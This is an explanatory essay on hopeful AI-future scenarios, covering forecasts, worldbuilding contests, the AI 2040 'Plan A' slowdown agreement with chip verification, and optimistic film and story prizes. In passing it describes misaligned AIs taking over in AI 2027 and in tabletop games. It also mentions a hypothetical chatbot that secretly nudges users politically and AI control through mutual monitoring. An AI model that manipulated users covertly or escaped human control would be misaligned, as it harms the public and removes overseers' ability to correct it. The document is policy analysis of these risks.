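| Will the top two AI labs together have an annual revenue run rate above $1 trillion in 2030 (in 2026 dollars)? | 70% | 9 |
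| Will employment in US knowledge-intensive sectors fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030? | 6% | 11 |
| Will the US have passed a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030? | 85% | 59 |

The revenue forecast, if correct, counts against d/acc, because so much income at two companies would not look like decentralisation. But only nine people had made a forecast. Many more people forecast the cybersecurity law, and they gave it a high probability, but this hardly helps to choose between the scenarios because such a law would fit tool AI, d/acc and a race to AGI about equally well.

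The employment question shows that a criterion can fail to measure what people care about. It covers two official categories: finance and insurance, and professional, scientific and technical services. If employment fell by half a percent every month for two years, about 11 percent of the jobs would disappear (0.995²⁴ is about 0.887), but the question would still resolve as "no". The forecast of 6 percent therefore offers limited reassurance to anyone who hopes that AI will help office workers rather than replace them.

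### What a low forecast means

The date for general AI matters most to the tool AI scenario, in which people get the benefits of AI without building general AI. The community's median forecast was February 2033, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2029 to June 2041. That implies a 25 to 50 percent chance, perhaps about 40 percent, of reaching the end of 2035 without general AI.

That 40 percent is a rough ceiling on the chance of the tool AI scenario. It is rough because Metaculus and Foresight may define general AI slightly differently, and because a company could build such a system without announcing it. The scenario itself must be less likely, because general AI might fail to arrive for other reasons, such as developers finding it too difficult or running out of money. If people had deliberately kept to tools in a quarter of the worlds without general AI, the chance would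 be 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 percent.

If forecasters gave this future a 10 percent chance, a government shouldn't expect it to come about on its own. The future may still be desirable, and trying to bring it about could still succeed, since forecasters have to allow for the possibility that nobody tries.

Suppose forecasters see a 10 percent chance that the leading countries agree to limit autonomous AI. They give the tool AI future a 60 percent chance with an agreement and a 3 percent chance without one. The overall forecast is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 9 percent. People who see only that total may give up, but the separate forecasts show that the tool AI future is twenty times as likely with an agreement, which may lead some of them to work on one.

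Forecasters can give those separate numbers if asked a conditional question, such as "If the countries agree to limit autonomous AI by 2030, will there be no general AI by the end of 2035?" But the gap between 60 and 3 percent could overstate the agreement's effect. Countries might agree only after a frightening accident, and the accident might slow developers down even without an agreement.

Milestones also differ in how much of the scenario depends on them. Given a very low forecast for capital dividend funds, Petrini and Erkers would have to find another way of sharing income, perhaps through taxes, but the future they describe could still be possible. The arrival of general AI in 2031 would rule that future out. Counting the likely milestones would miss this difference.

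Forecasts are more useful to a scenario's writers than a simple pass or fail, because they show which steps need a better explanation. They are less useful for judging whether the future it describes is desirable.

### A course, two challenges and a film

Foresight has also tried to get more people to write scenarios. Its Existential Hope programme, which Erkers runs, offers a free Udemy course that requires no technical background. *We made a course about AI, the future & hope* describes worldbuilding as a way to think through the risks and opportunities of AI in areas including governance, climate and economics. The guest lecturers include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who discusses the leading AI companies, and the economist Anton Korinek, who discusses AI's economic effects. In *elteerkers's quick takes*, Erkers invited more experienced thinkers to contribute their own scenarios.

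In one assignment in the *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, students describe a single technology in 2035, including what problem it solves, how it changes life, how AI amplifies its effects, who drives its development, and what new norms or unintended consequences follow. They also have to choose whether it uses "Tool AI or Replacement AI". Having to name unintended consequences will probably help beginners write better scenarios. The choice between two kinds of AI is less helpful, because few people would pick something called "replacement" for their ideal world, and the same AI can be both kinds, for example if it assists a doctor and replaces her receptionist.

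The institute had earlier held its own worldbuilding challenge about 2045. In the winning world, "Cities of Orare", AI-powered prediction markets amplify collective intelligence. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so a one-dollar contract that sells for 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent. The second-place world, "Rising Choir", has a humanoid robot in every household, abundant solar energy, and a system called V.O.I.C.E. that helps people take part in democracy. The two ideas could complement each other, because a city that uses markets to predict the effects of a new tram line still needs a way for residents to say whether they want it.

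On 12 May 2026 the programme announced the AI Futures Challenge 2026 in *We're giving away $10K to map AI futures worth building* (2026). The contest was for young people, and students and beginners were welcome. Entrants were to take the 90-minute course and then build a realistic world that AI had changed for the better. The contest offered a grand prize of $5,000 and five bounties of $1,000 each, and the deadline was 30 June. The short course and open invitation made it much easier to enter than the Future of Life Institute's contest, which required a 23-year timeline and answers to 14 questions.

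The programme also worked with Elizabeth Cox, a former TED-Ed producer, to make an animated short film about an ordinary day in 2035. It follows a woman who works as an AI auditor in a world where medical and scientific breakthroughs have come early and AI has given people more time. According to *A day in your life in 2035*, people from Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities contributed to the film's scenario. The motive was much like Aguirre's for the 2045 contest. In 2018, Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute, had looked online for material about good AI futures and found almost nothing.

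The programme asked viewers what was missing, and one reader answered that it was other people. The auditor seems to live alone. She works alone, meets her friends virtually, and rides an empty train. The children at the school she passes are in the same place, but each has a separate screen. She does visit a man who is all "nature and happiness", but the reader thought the visit felt like decoration and wondered why she hadn't just phoned him.

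This is one viewer's reaction, and others may have liked the quiet. But it shows something that forecasts would miss, because every technical milestone in the film could come true on time and this viewer still wouldn't want to live there. The reader suggested letting the children spend most of the day together, outside the classroom or at least moving about. The auditor could go to an office, which would also give her a better reason to take the train. If she discussed the information the AI brings up with her colleagues, the reader added, they would be more likely to come up with questions than she is reading it alone.

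## The hopeful scenario as a plan: AI 2040 and its forerunners

The 2045 contest and the Foresight Institute's two scenarios describe futures that many people might want, but a government that liked one would still have to work out what to do first. Some writers think a hopeful scenario is useful mainly when it sets out, step by step, the decisions that lead to the good outcome. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A and published on 9 July 2026, is a very detailed example. In it, governments delay superintelligence by ten years and use the time to make it safe.

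Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, argued in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this kind of writing is useful because people can't regulate AI sensibly, or even react to events, unless they know what they are aiming for. Aguirre made the same argument for the 2045 contest. Alexander also wanted a standard for judging proposals, so that when a politician calls for a job retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it would lead and whether that is as good as Plan A.

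### Success stories before Plan A

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues posted a report called "What success looks like" on the Effective Altruism Forum. They sketched several ways in which transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) could go well. In one, alignment is much easier than expected. In another, an accident frightens governments into regulating AI, and in a third the US and China lead a global cooperative effort. Cooperation is something governments can choose, unlike how easy alignment turns out to be.

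Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting" in the same year. It means planning for transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. Karnofsky went through the options of a hypothetical company, Magma, that expects to build such a system shortly with known methods. The assumption needn't be the most likely one, but it lets planners work with existing companies, laws and techniques, whereas someone planning for 2070 would have to imagine them. The plan may be of little use if transformative AI arrives much later.

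Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added dates and numbers in *AI 2027*. They wrote their scenario one period at a time, without choosing the ending in advance. In the resulting "race" ending, a fictional company called OpenBrain keeps relying on an AI that shows signs of misalignment, and humanity dies out. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In it, OpenBrain replaces the suspect AI with one that people can understand better, and humanity survives.

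The slowdown ending is hopeful only by comparison, since a few people end up controlling superintelligence. The AI Futures Project later summed up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended neither, because they were trying to predict accurately. They encouraged readers to disagree and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. To enter such a contest, a critic has to write a scenario as well as find flaws in someone else's.

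Many readers still wanted to know what the authors thought people should do. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, compared the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw by an American football team about to lose. The ending showed that things could turn out well in theory, but it wasn't a strategy.

### The agreement of 2029

Plan A, the same team's strategy, starts from a forecast that if nobody intervenes, American companies will fully automate AI research in 2030 and reach superintelligence about a year later. Hamamoto (2026) goes through the story year by year in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. In 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes that the US and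 China stop racing, and China accepts.

AI 2040 assumes a wise America but not a wise China, so the story needs believable reasons for China to accept an enforced tie. Chinese leaders in the story fear unemployment, unrest and uncontrollable AI, as American leaders do. They are also losing the race, so a tie would suit them.

Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. Computer chips make this easier because only a few factories can produce advanced AI chips, and training a leading model takes so many of them that a company can hardly hide the building that houses them. In the story, companies first declare their large chip purchases and sales, starting with buyers of more than 10,000 "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of computing power, or compute). Within a year, the declarations cover every company with more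 than 0.001 percent of the world's compute.

About 1 percent of chip sales still can't be traced, partly because smugglers kept no records of their customers. Analysts use satellite images to find half of these chips, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

Meanwhile, everyone stops training new models. Companies are still allowed to run existing models for customers (inference). Inspectors install devices that would reveal any new training. By the end of the year, most countries have joined what is now called the Consortium.

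In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that governments could start without any new technology. Inspectors could visit the data centres and feel whether the chips were cold, and therefore switched off. This would be expensive, because the chips couldn't serve customers while they were off. He estimated that developing and making the first devices to avoid this problem would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

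### Four principles

Training resumes in 2030 under four principles.

The first is to buy time. The Consortium forbids companies from setting off an intelligence explosion. AI keeps improving each year until 2035, when it matches or surpasses the top human experts in every field. The Consortium then pauses development at that level, where the authors think people could probably still control AI.

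The next step is "total research transparency", in which companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods and hidden aims. Kokotajlo's example was a chatbot that secretly nudges its users towards the company's favourite candidate. Such a campaign works best in secret, because people who knew about it would be on their guard.

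The companies do not publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two main reasons for this. A secret project could use published weights to start its own intelligence explosion, and terrorists could remove a model's safeguards and ask it for help with a biological weapon.

The Consortium also wants AI to spread widely, and slower progress and published research largely make that happen. During an intelligence explosion, a company with a six-month lead could have AI vastly more capable than its rivals', but at an ordinary pace the same lead matters much less. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up, so no single president or chief executive has an AI workforce that nobody else can match.

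Finally, the Consortium wants to be able to reverse its progress. It favours larger data centres over better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't make everyone forget an algorithm. It also adopts "mutually assured compute destruction", under which the US builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, within easy reach of the other country's forces. If the deal ended, each country would try to seize the other's chips, and the owner would destroy them first. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a further safeguard, in which American chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China.

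The pause of 2035 gives researchers time to solve alignment. At first they rely on control, meaning that independently trained AIs monitor one another while teams of testers try to break these safeguards. They then make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, using better training and tools for examining the inside of a model. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, perhaps thinking a hundred times as fast as humans. If they fail, the pause can continue. In the story they succeed, and in 2040 regulators begin to allow superintelligence.

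### An economy that doubles every year

Even with the delay, change would feel fast to the people living through it. In Hamamoto's account, the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032. Weighted by economic value, AIs and robots do about 20 percent of labour that year and about 85 percent in 2035. Governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year.

Most people lose their jobs in the scenario. By Hamamoto's figures, the employment rate falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038, while 80,000 Hours put it at 8 percent by 2036 or 2037. The team has revised the scenario since July, which may explain the difference.

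Companies pay for permits to use compute and robots, and most of the money goes to American adults as a "citizen's dividend". Each adult gets $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People outside the US get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in the same years. The American payment is therefore about 38 times as large in 2032 and about 111 times as large in 2035. The authors consider this unfair but included it as a concession to political reality, and Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run.

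Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that growth of 50 percent in one year was more than "science fantasy". He thought even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. Mowshowitz agreed that the growth figures were optimistic, but thought slower growth would hardly affect the plan's recommendations.

That is true of the chip inspections but not of the dividend. The US has roughly 265 million adults, so paying each of them $45,000 would cost about $12 trillion, or around two fifths of the country's 2025 output. Paying each of them $1 million would cost nearly nine times that output. If the economy grew by 5 percent a year, no government could afford either payment. Slower automation would presumably also leave more people in work, but there could still be many unemployed people and not enough money for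 them if AI had replaced most office workers while robots were still too clumsy to build houses cheaply.

### Recommendation and prediction

*AI 2040* recommends that governments carry out Plan A and predicts what would follow if they did. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), announcing it on their blog, described it as what should happen, not what will, but that description applies only to the governments' decisions.

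The story therefore runs forwards from a set of decisions. Entrants in the 2045 contest had to describe a world that turned out well, whereas Plan A could, at least in principle, have ended with its policies failing. In the terms of Börjeson and colleagues, most of Plan A is a predictive what-if scenario, even though its purpose is to recommend something.

They call the method "scenario scrutiny". An advocate of a policy tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which the policy succeeds. The authors think most AI policies would fail this test, because the writer would find that success is less likely than it seemed or has unpleasant side effects. They suspect that, for this reason, people rarely try it on their own proposals.

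Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to criticise Plan A before it came out, found it hard to tell which parts were recommendations and which were included for realism. Mowshowitz, who reported the complaint, noted that many other readers had the same trouble. Kokotajlo admitted that the team could have been clearer. He said that everything outside the main recommendations is a prediction by default, but that some parts, such as the dividend, are grey areas. He recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but the amount is his guess at what American voters would accept.

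AI 2040 also has to assume values for background variables such as the difficulty of alignment. As Mowshowitz accepted, alignment must be hard enough for the world to need Plan A, yet easy enough for researchers to solve before the agreement falls apart. If it is easier, the delay wastes years of medical and economic progress, and if it is harder, the delay may not be enough. Choosing a difficulty between the two just to make the plot work would be a subtler version of the 2045 contest's "easy mode". AI 2040 partly avoids this by letting the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, although a longer pause gives the agreement more time to collapse.

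Their other test was a tabletop exercise, a game in which people play presidents, companies and AIs. The team has run about 100 games. Most started from something like AI 2027, a few months before AI could do AI research by itself, and the players usually let AIs improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more. About ten games began after the US and China had informally agreed to attempt something like Plan A. Kokotajlo said these went much better on average.

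Some of the games still ended badly. In one, players limited compute but left out research transparency. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress over several years. A new American government then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thought something like this had happened about twice. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

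These games are more useful for exposing failures than for estimating the chance of success. The player in charge of the AIs decided whether they were misaligned, which could settle the outcome, and in the Plan A games the organisers had assumed the hardest diplomatic step. The failures suggest that transparency is necessary, although Kokotajlo thought it the part of Plan A least likely to happen.

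### Comparing Plan A with its rivals

The authors also wrote short scenarios for other choices that the US could make in 2029. In a supplement, Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each would turn out if the US attempted it. Hamamoto gives his figures alongside the chance that the authors, each answering separately, gave to each plan actually happening:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
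|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow down under a verified agreement | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but confident that Plan A was substantially better than the plans below it in the table. 80,000 Hours gave Plan A "or something like it" a slightly higher chance of happening, 5 to 20 percent.

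On these figures, Plan A has a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover, about three times the 25 percent chance after a race. If there is no takeover, the chance of a great future is 58 percent under Plan A (0.42 ÷ 0.72) and 40 percent after a race. So Plan A's advantage comes mostly from keeping AI under control and less from spreading power and wealth.

The table also helps to decide whether an unlikely plan is worth campaigning for. If a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from a race to Plan A, it raises the chance of a great future by 0.01 × (0.42 − 0.10), or 0.32 percentage points. Moving the same amount from a race to American regulation adds 0.15 points. Campaigners should therefore prefer Plan A unless the same effort would move more than about twice as much probability to regulation. Regulation may well be that much easier to achieve, since it needs no agreement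 with China.

Kokotajlo has since told 80,000 Hours that he wished the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies before approaching China. American negotiators would be more credible if their country had already accepted some of the burdens, and the US would get some of the benefits of regulation immediately. He also thought there was about an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the agreement in the scenario begins.

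In August the team proposed several domestic measures. One would make companies use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70 percent, to serve outside customers. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo said he had changed his mind mostly because of feedback from others. This supports the case for publishing a detailed plan, because critics could object to the order of two particular steps and would have found less to correct in a general call for international cooperation.

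The authors disagree about how dangerous a race would be. Kokotajlo put the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race at 10 percent, while Ryan Greenblatt put it at 55 percent. The authors who gave an estimate for Plan A were much closer together, at 70 to 81 percent. Plan A therefore improves the odds by at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo but by at most 26 for Greenblatt, and the smaller gain makes the downsides of a delay harder to justify.

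People outside the team disagree even more. Mowshowitz thought that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

### Stopping altogether

The table omits Plan S, for "shut it all down", in which governments stop improving the most capable AI for at least several years. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so well-meaning officials would find it harder to get wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect any agreement to break down eventually. By then, researchers would have learned a lot about alignment under Plan A, more than under Plan S, because they would have worked with more capable AIs.

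The choice therefore depends largely on how long an agreement would last. In a reply under Mowshowitz's post, a member of the team put the chance that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50 percent. If that risk is spread evenly over ten years, it is nearly 7 percent a year. At that rate, the agreement would have a 71 percent chance of lasting five years and a 25 percent chance of lasting twenty. Kokotajlo said that evidence that agreements can last for decades would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S.

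Alexander gave two more reasons for not waiting too long. First, China might have hidden about 1.5 percent of its compute, and the team estimated that a secret project with those chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Second, chips and algorithms keep improving, so someone could eventually train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, and inspectors couldn't monitor every university.

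### If the agreement collapses

A 50 percent chance of failure is hard to reconcile with Lifland's 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. Even if AI never takes over while the agreement holds, the chance of avoiding a takeover after it fails must be at least 44 percent, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.72. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover in a race without any agreement at only 25 percent, so a world in which Plan A had failed would have to be much safer than one that never tried it.

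Kokotajlo made a weaker claim, that a collapse would leave the world no worse off than if there had been no deal, and "maybe somewhat better", since scientists would understand AI better by then. The figures could be consistent if the agreement failed late, when researchers had done most of the work, or if it weakened without ending. The two estimates may also come from different people. Still, much of Plan A's expected benefit must come from worlds in which the agreement fails, so the arrangements for destroying chips are very important.

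While the agreement holds, countries keep building data centres, and if it ends they can use them all to race. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, called this danger "dry tinder". By the scenario's own figures, the compute available for such a race could grow more than 200-fold by 2034. If 0.001 percent of the world's compute in the first year of the deal is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, the total that year is about 280 million, and by 2034 it is 60 billion.

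Davidson accepted that this is a minor drawback for people who think a race would almost certainly kill everyone. But if the risk of extinction were only 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the additional data centres could cause the explosion that the agreement was meant to prevent.

According to Thomas Larsen, who led the project, the decision to keep building depends on rapid growth in compute bringing large benefits, and on verification and the destruction of chips both being reliable. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, whose author thinks the plan is excellent, notes that Larsen's argument fails if any of these assumptions is false.

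Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubted that the destruction of chips would be reliable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country can still retaliate after an attack, for example from submarines. Data centres in Mongolia could not survive an attack in this way. In a crisis, each country might therefore act first, and a false alarm could lead to the destruction of very valuable property. Friedman also objected that *AI 2040* treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places rather than as countries with interests of their own. In the story both countries receive money, jobs and a share of the AI economy, but either might decide that this did not make up for becoming a target.

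### The politics

The most familiar complaint is that too many unlikely things have to go right. Kokotajlo himself thought a major deal with China, a real slowdown by the companies and total research transparency were all unlikely. Mowshowitz replied that the real future will also contain many unlikely events, and any good plan to change the world has to bring some about. He mentioned the Covid pandemic, when governments closed much of the economy and handed out trillions in cash, either of which would have sounded absurd months earlier.

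This is a good answer to someone who calls the story improbable just because it is detailed, but it is less convincing as a defence of the plan. The world could get through the pandemic in many ways, whereas Plan A needs particular things to happen. Mowshowitz added that a plan shouldn't rely on too many specific pieces of luck. Plan A does have some flexibility. Kokotajlo suggested that if countries refused to publish their research, each might let the other's AI inspect its data centres, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then be deleted. The technology for this does not exist yet.

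A columnist at Semafor thought Plan A read "a bit like a fairy tale", in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. The columnist also wondered whether its promise of prosperity might persuade people better than fear had. Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped others would turn it into something more inspiring.

His answer doesn't address the charge of wishful thinking, but the method partly does. Only American leaders are unusually wise in the story. The Chinese government agrees because it expects to gain, and it cheats if it can. This doesn't explain how America becomes wise, which Friedman and others regard as the hard part. A reader of the team's announcement, Tóth Csaba, thought few politicians would connect AI with China the way the team does. He also wondered why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies,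 which would be popular and may already be within its legal power.

China's agreement is uncertain as well. Kokotajlo said the US keeps its lead in compute throughout. In Hamamoto's account, the US gets 35 percent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 percent, and everyone else 45 percent. One critic whom Mowshowitz discussed thought China might accept equality with America but never a treaty that confirmed its inferiority. Mowshowitz thought that if this was right, there was probably no deal both countries would accept, though desperate times could change their minds. The critic has found a tension in the scenario, since each country would be keener on a deal if its own position were weaker.

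*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A, which explains in detail how countries would watch each other and destroy each other's chips, has almost nothing on how they would make decisions together. Kokotajlo regarded this as realistic. Each country would regulate its own companies, then argue, bargain and threaten when it disliked what another country allowed. He compared this to the constant contact between American and Soviet officials during the Second World War, when the two countries cooperated without trusting each other.

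But those countries were fighting a common enemy that both could see. Members of the Consortium might disagree about whether a particular AI was dangerous, and inspectors couldn't settle that by counting chips. Kokotajlo thought the most likely way for Plan A to fail was for regulators to approve an AI that they wrongly believed to be safe.

### Life under Plan A, and after it

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that the world could have millions of expert-level AIs for years without losing control of them, however well governments regulated them. Readers had raised similar objections to the rules of the 2045 contest, but the Plan A team could explain how its safeguards would work. Legal projects would be monitored, and a secret one would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The team estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that a secret project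 would reach the level of top human experts undetected by 2040. But the commenter was also worried about the legal AIs, and controlling those depends on whether AIs can be trusted to monitor one another.

Even if control holds, not everyone would want to live in this world. Pethokoukis questioned whether people would accept such a large fall in employment. Kokotajlo described life in the late 2030s as materially wonderful, with cheap goods and new homes built by robots, but he expected massive social disruption, some of it bad. New ideologies, many invented by AIs, would replace old ones. A dividend can replace lost wages but not colleagues or a reason to get up, and the scenario's economic model can't show whether people would find these elsewhere.

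The ending alarmed readers more. In 2040 people hand over so many institutions and machines to AIs that they could no longer shut all the AIs down. Kokotajlo said many readers were "really freaked out" by the story's transhumanist ending, in which technology changes human life itself. Part of him wished the team had left it out, but he also thought readers were right to be alarmed and hoped they would work out what they wanted instead.

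Ngo would have preferred a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would have too. In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, one author defended handing most remaining problems to AIs, provided the AIs were good enough at philosophy to solve them. But the author conceded that making them that good might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. A mistake at this stage would be worse than one in 2030, when people could still switch the AIs off, because that ability is Plan A's protection against mistakes.

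## Hopeful stories meant to change expectations

Some supporters of hopeful AI futures care more about how many people a story reaches than about how well it explains the route to a good outcome, because millions might watch a film but few people will ever read how Plan A would trace missing computer chips. They think people's expectations come largely from stories and affect both what the public will accept and what engineers try to build.

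The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes hopeful stories as "both compass and catalyst" for innovation. Its main example is the optimistic science fiction of the 1960s, above all *Star Trek*. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, which announced a film contest in 2026, lists devices that appeared in *Star Trek* and similar works before they became common, including handheld communicators, video calls and voice assistants.

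The list shows that the stories came before the products, but not that the stories caused them. AT&T demonstrated video calls to the public at the 1964 World's Fair, two years before *Star Trek* first aired, so the writers may have borrowed from the engineers. Peter Diamandis, who founded XPRIZE, is a better example of a story's influence. According to the Observer's *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative*, watching *Star Trek* as a child inspired him to start companies in health, space and education.

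A story doesn't have to be hopeful to inspire people like him, though. Neal Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in his 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, which has a fairly grim setting, and technology companies later spent billions of dollars trying to build one.

### The Future Vision XPRIZE

XPRIZE is a foundation that runs large prize contests in fields such as private spaceflight and carbon removal. Peter Diamandis explained its first film contest in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers who portray AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He challenged the reporter to name one positive film about technology, and asked why people would want to live in the future if they had seen only frightening pictures of it. *The Martian* and *Big Hero 6* would both be fair answers to his challenge. He also wanted the entries to "flood" YouTube, according to COINTURK FINANCE.

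Entrants had from 9 March to 15 August 2026 to submit a film or trailer of up to three minutes, with a treatment (a prose outline of the story) of at most 12 pages. They could use live action, animation, AI or a mixture. Diamandis did not want films written and made entirely by AI.

Descriptions of the brief differ. Kelley and Inteligencia's *Future Vision XPRIZE* says the future could contain real danger as long as humanity "still figures something out". The jobs site Internshala's *Sci-Fi film competition* is narrower and says entrants should portray technology, especially AI, as the main reason humanity thrives and not as an existential threat. A film about people who cooperate to stop a dangerous AI would fit the first description but hardly the second.

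The organisers advertised more than $3.5 million in prizes. The winner receives $2.5 million towards a feature film and $100,000 to develop the screenplay, and four runners-up get $100,000 each. XPRIZE (2026) also promised $10,000 to each of ten finalists, and there was an audience prize of $50,000. These sums add up to $3.15 million, about four fifths of which is for one film. Mega (2026) reports in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* that the $2.5 million is an equity investment, so whoever provides it gets a stake in the film. Republic Film plans to let the public invest too.

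More than 2,500 entries arrived, or about 125 hours of film at three minutes each. Range Media Partners, a talent management company that will also support the winner's production, was to help screen the entries and pick five finalists, according to Particle.news' *XPRIZE Opens $3.5 Million Future Vision Prize for Optimistic Sci‑Fi on Screen*. By the end of August, 50 entries had been listed for the audience prize. Kelley (2026), in *Future Vision XPRIZE*, invited readers to vote on these trailers by choosing the better of two each time.

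Some people complained about the judging and the content of certain videos. XPRIZE replied that a partner was managing the review and that its own staff had not been directly involved in judging so far. It removed videos it considered inconsistent with its values from its YouTube playlist and promised to take an active part in the final phases.

The five finalists showed their work in Los Angeles in September to a jury of Stephenson, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, Mira Lane of Google, John Zissimos of Salesforce, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. The jury chose *The Gifted*, which also won the public vote. The runners-up were *Nobody Dies on Mars*, *Thorne Protocol*, *Senti* and *Slingshot*.

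### What fits into a trailer

*The Gifted* is about an 11-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her diary and recordings of her voice. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), something emerges across the town's networks and quietly cares for everyone in town. An Albanian news report, *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, adds that this AI never gives orders and only asks. The filmmaker, who works under the name Jeff Synthesized, did the directing, editing, music and sound mix alone while working long hours at his job. He believes technology's greatest promise lies in empathy and human connection.

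The premise is easy to understand and care about. Viewers may remember a boy who misses his mother even if they would forget a figure for GDP growth in 2045.

The premise works for a film, but it includes very little about how to reach a good future. A town that wanted such an AI would need to know who pays for the computers, what happens to residents' private messages, whether anyone can switch the AI off, and why the AI is kind. In the story, a child makes it kind out of love, which in effect assumes that alignment is easy. Large companies can't yet guarantee that their models will behave well.

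No filmmaker could answer all these questions in three minutes. A narrator speaking nonstop at 150 words a minute would get through 450 words, while the 2045 contest allowed up to 3,750 words for the answers to its questions alone. A trailer also has to leave out the ending, because its purpose is to make people want to see the film. The treatment has more room for explanation, and the feature film will have more still, but the public voted on the trailers. Many voters probably chose the film they most wanted to watch, even if they would have preferred to live in a different future.

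### A story prize and a meme prize

Two smaller contests in 2026 had much the same aim but used very different formats. Metagov, an organisation concerned with online self-government, hosts the Protopian Prize for short stories. Kevin Kelly, one of the judges, coined "protopian" for an achievable future that improves step by step and is never perfect. The other is the Meme Prize, from the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme.

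| | Future Vision XPRIZE | Protopian Prize | Meme Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Film or trailer of up to 3 minutes, plus a treatment | Short story of 500 to 6,000 words | Images, videos under 2 minutes, threads or infographics |
| Subject | A hopeful future enabled by technology | Public AI, or democratic futures | A realistic future worth wanting |
| Main prize | $2.5 million investment and $100,000 | $5,000 in each of two categories | $10,000 |
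| Who chooses | Jury of five, with a separate public vote | Judges who include several novelists | Foresight's community, from a shortlist by the programme's team |

In *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, the Protopian judge kschroeder asked for futures that are somewhat better than today because of concrete actions people already know they can take. Stories in the public AI category might cover collective rather than corporate ownership, or AI that complements human strengths. Democratic futures stories might cover better public services or new ways to resist surveillance and disinformation. Entries closed on 31 July.

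A story of six thousand words can show how an institution works and who dislikes it. For example, it could describe a town whose libraries run their own AI and let members vote on what it learns from. It could include the meeting where local writers object to the use of their books, and the compromise that follows. A meme could show the library with a cheerful caption, but it would have little room for the dispute.

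Existential Hope judges memes by four criteria: clarity and appeal, optimism and accuracy, creativity, and "meme potential", meaning whether people would share the piece widely regardless of how many followers its maker has. Entrants must post their work publicly and may not pay to promote it. A picture has to show something possible, but its maker doesn't have to explain how it would come about. The deadline is 1 November 2026, and the programme will announce the winner in mid-November.

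Reach is valuable only if the story affects the people it reaches. Suppose a million people see a meme and it changes what one in 10,000 of them expects, while 2,000 people read a story and it changes what one in ten of them expects. The meme has then affected 100 people and the story 200. These figures are invented, and getting real ones would require experiments on readers and viewers.

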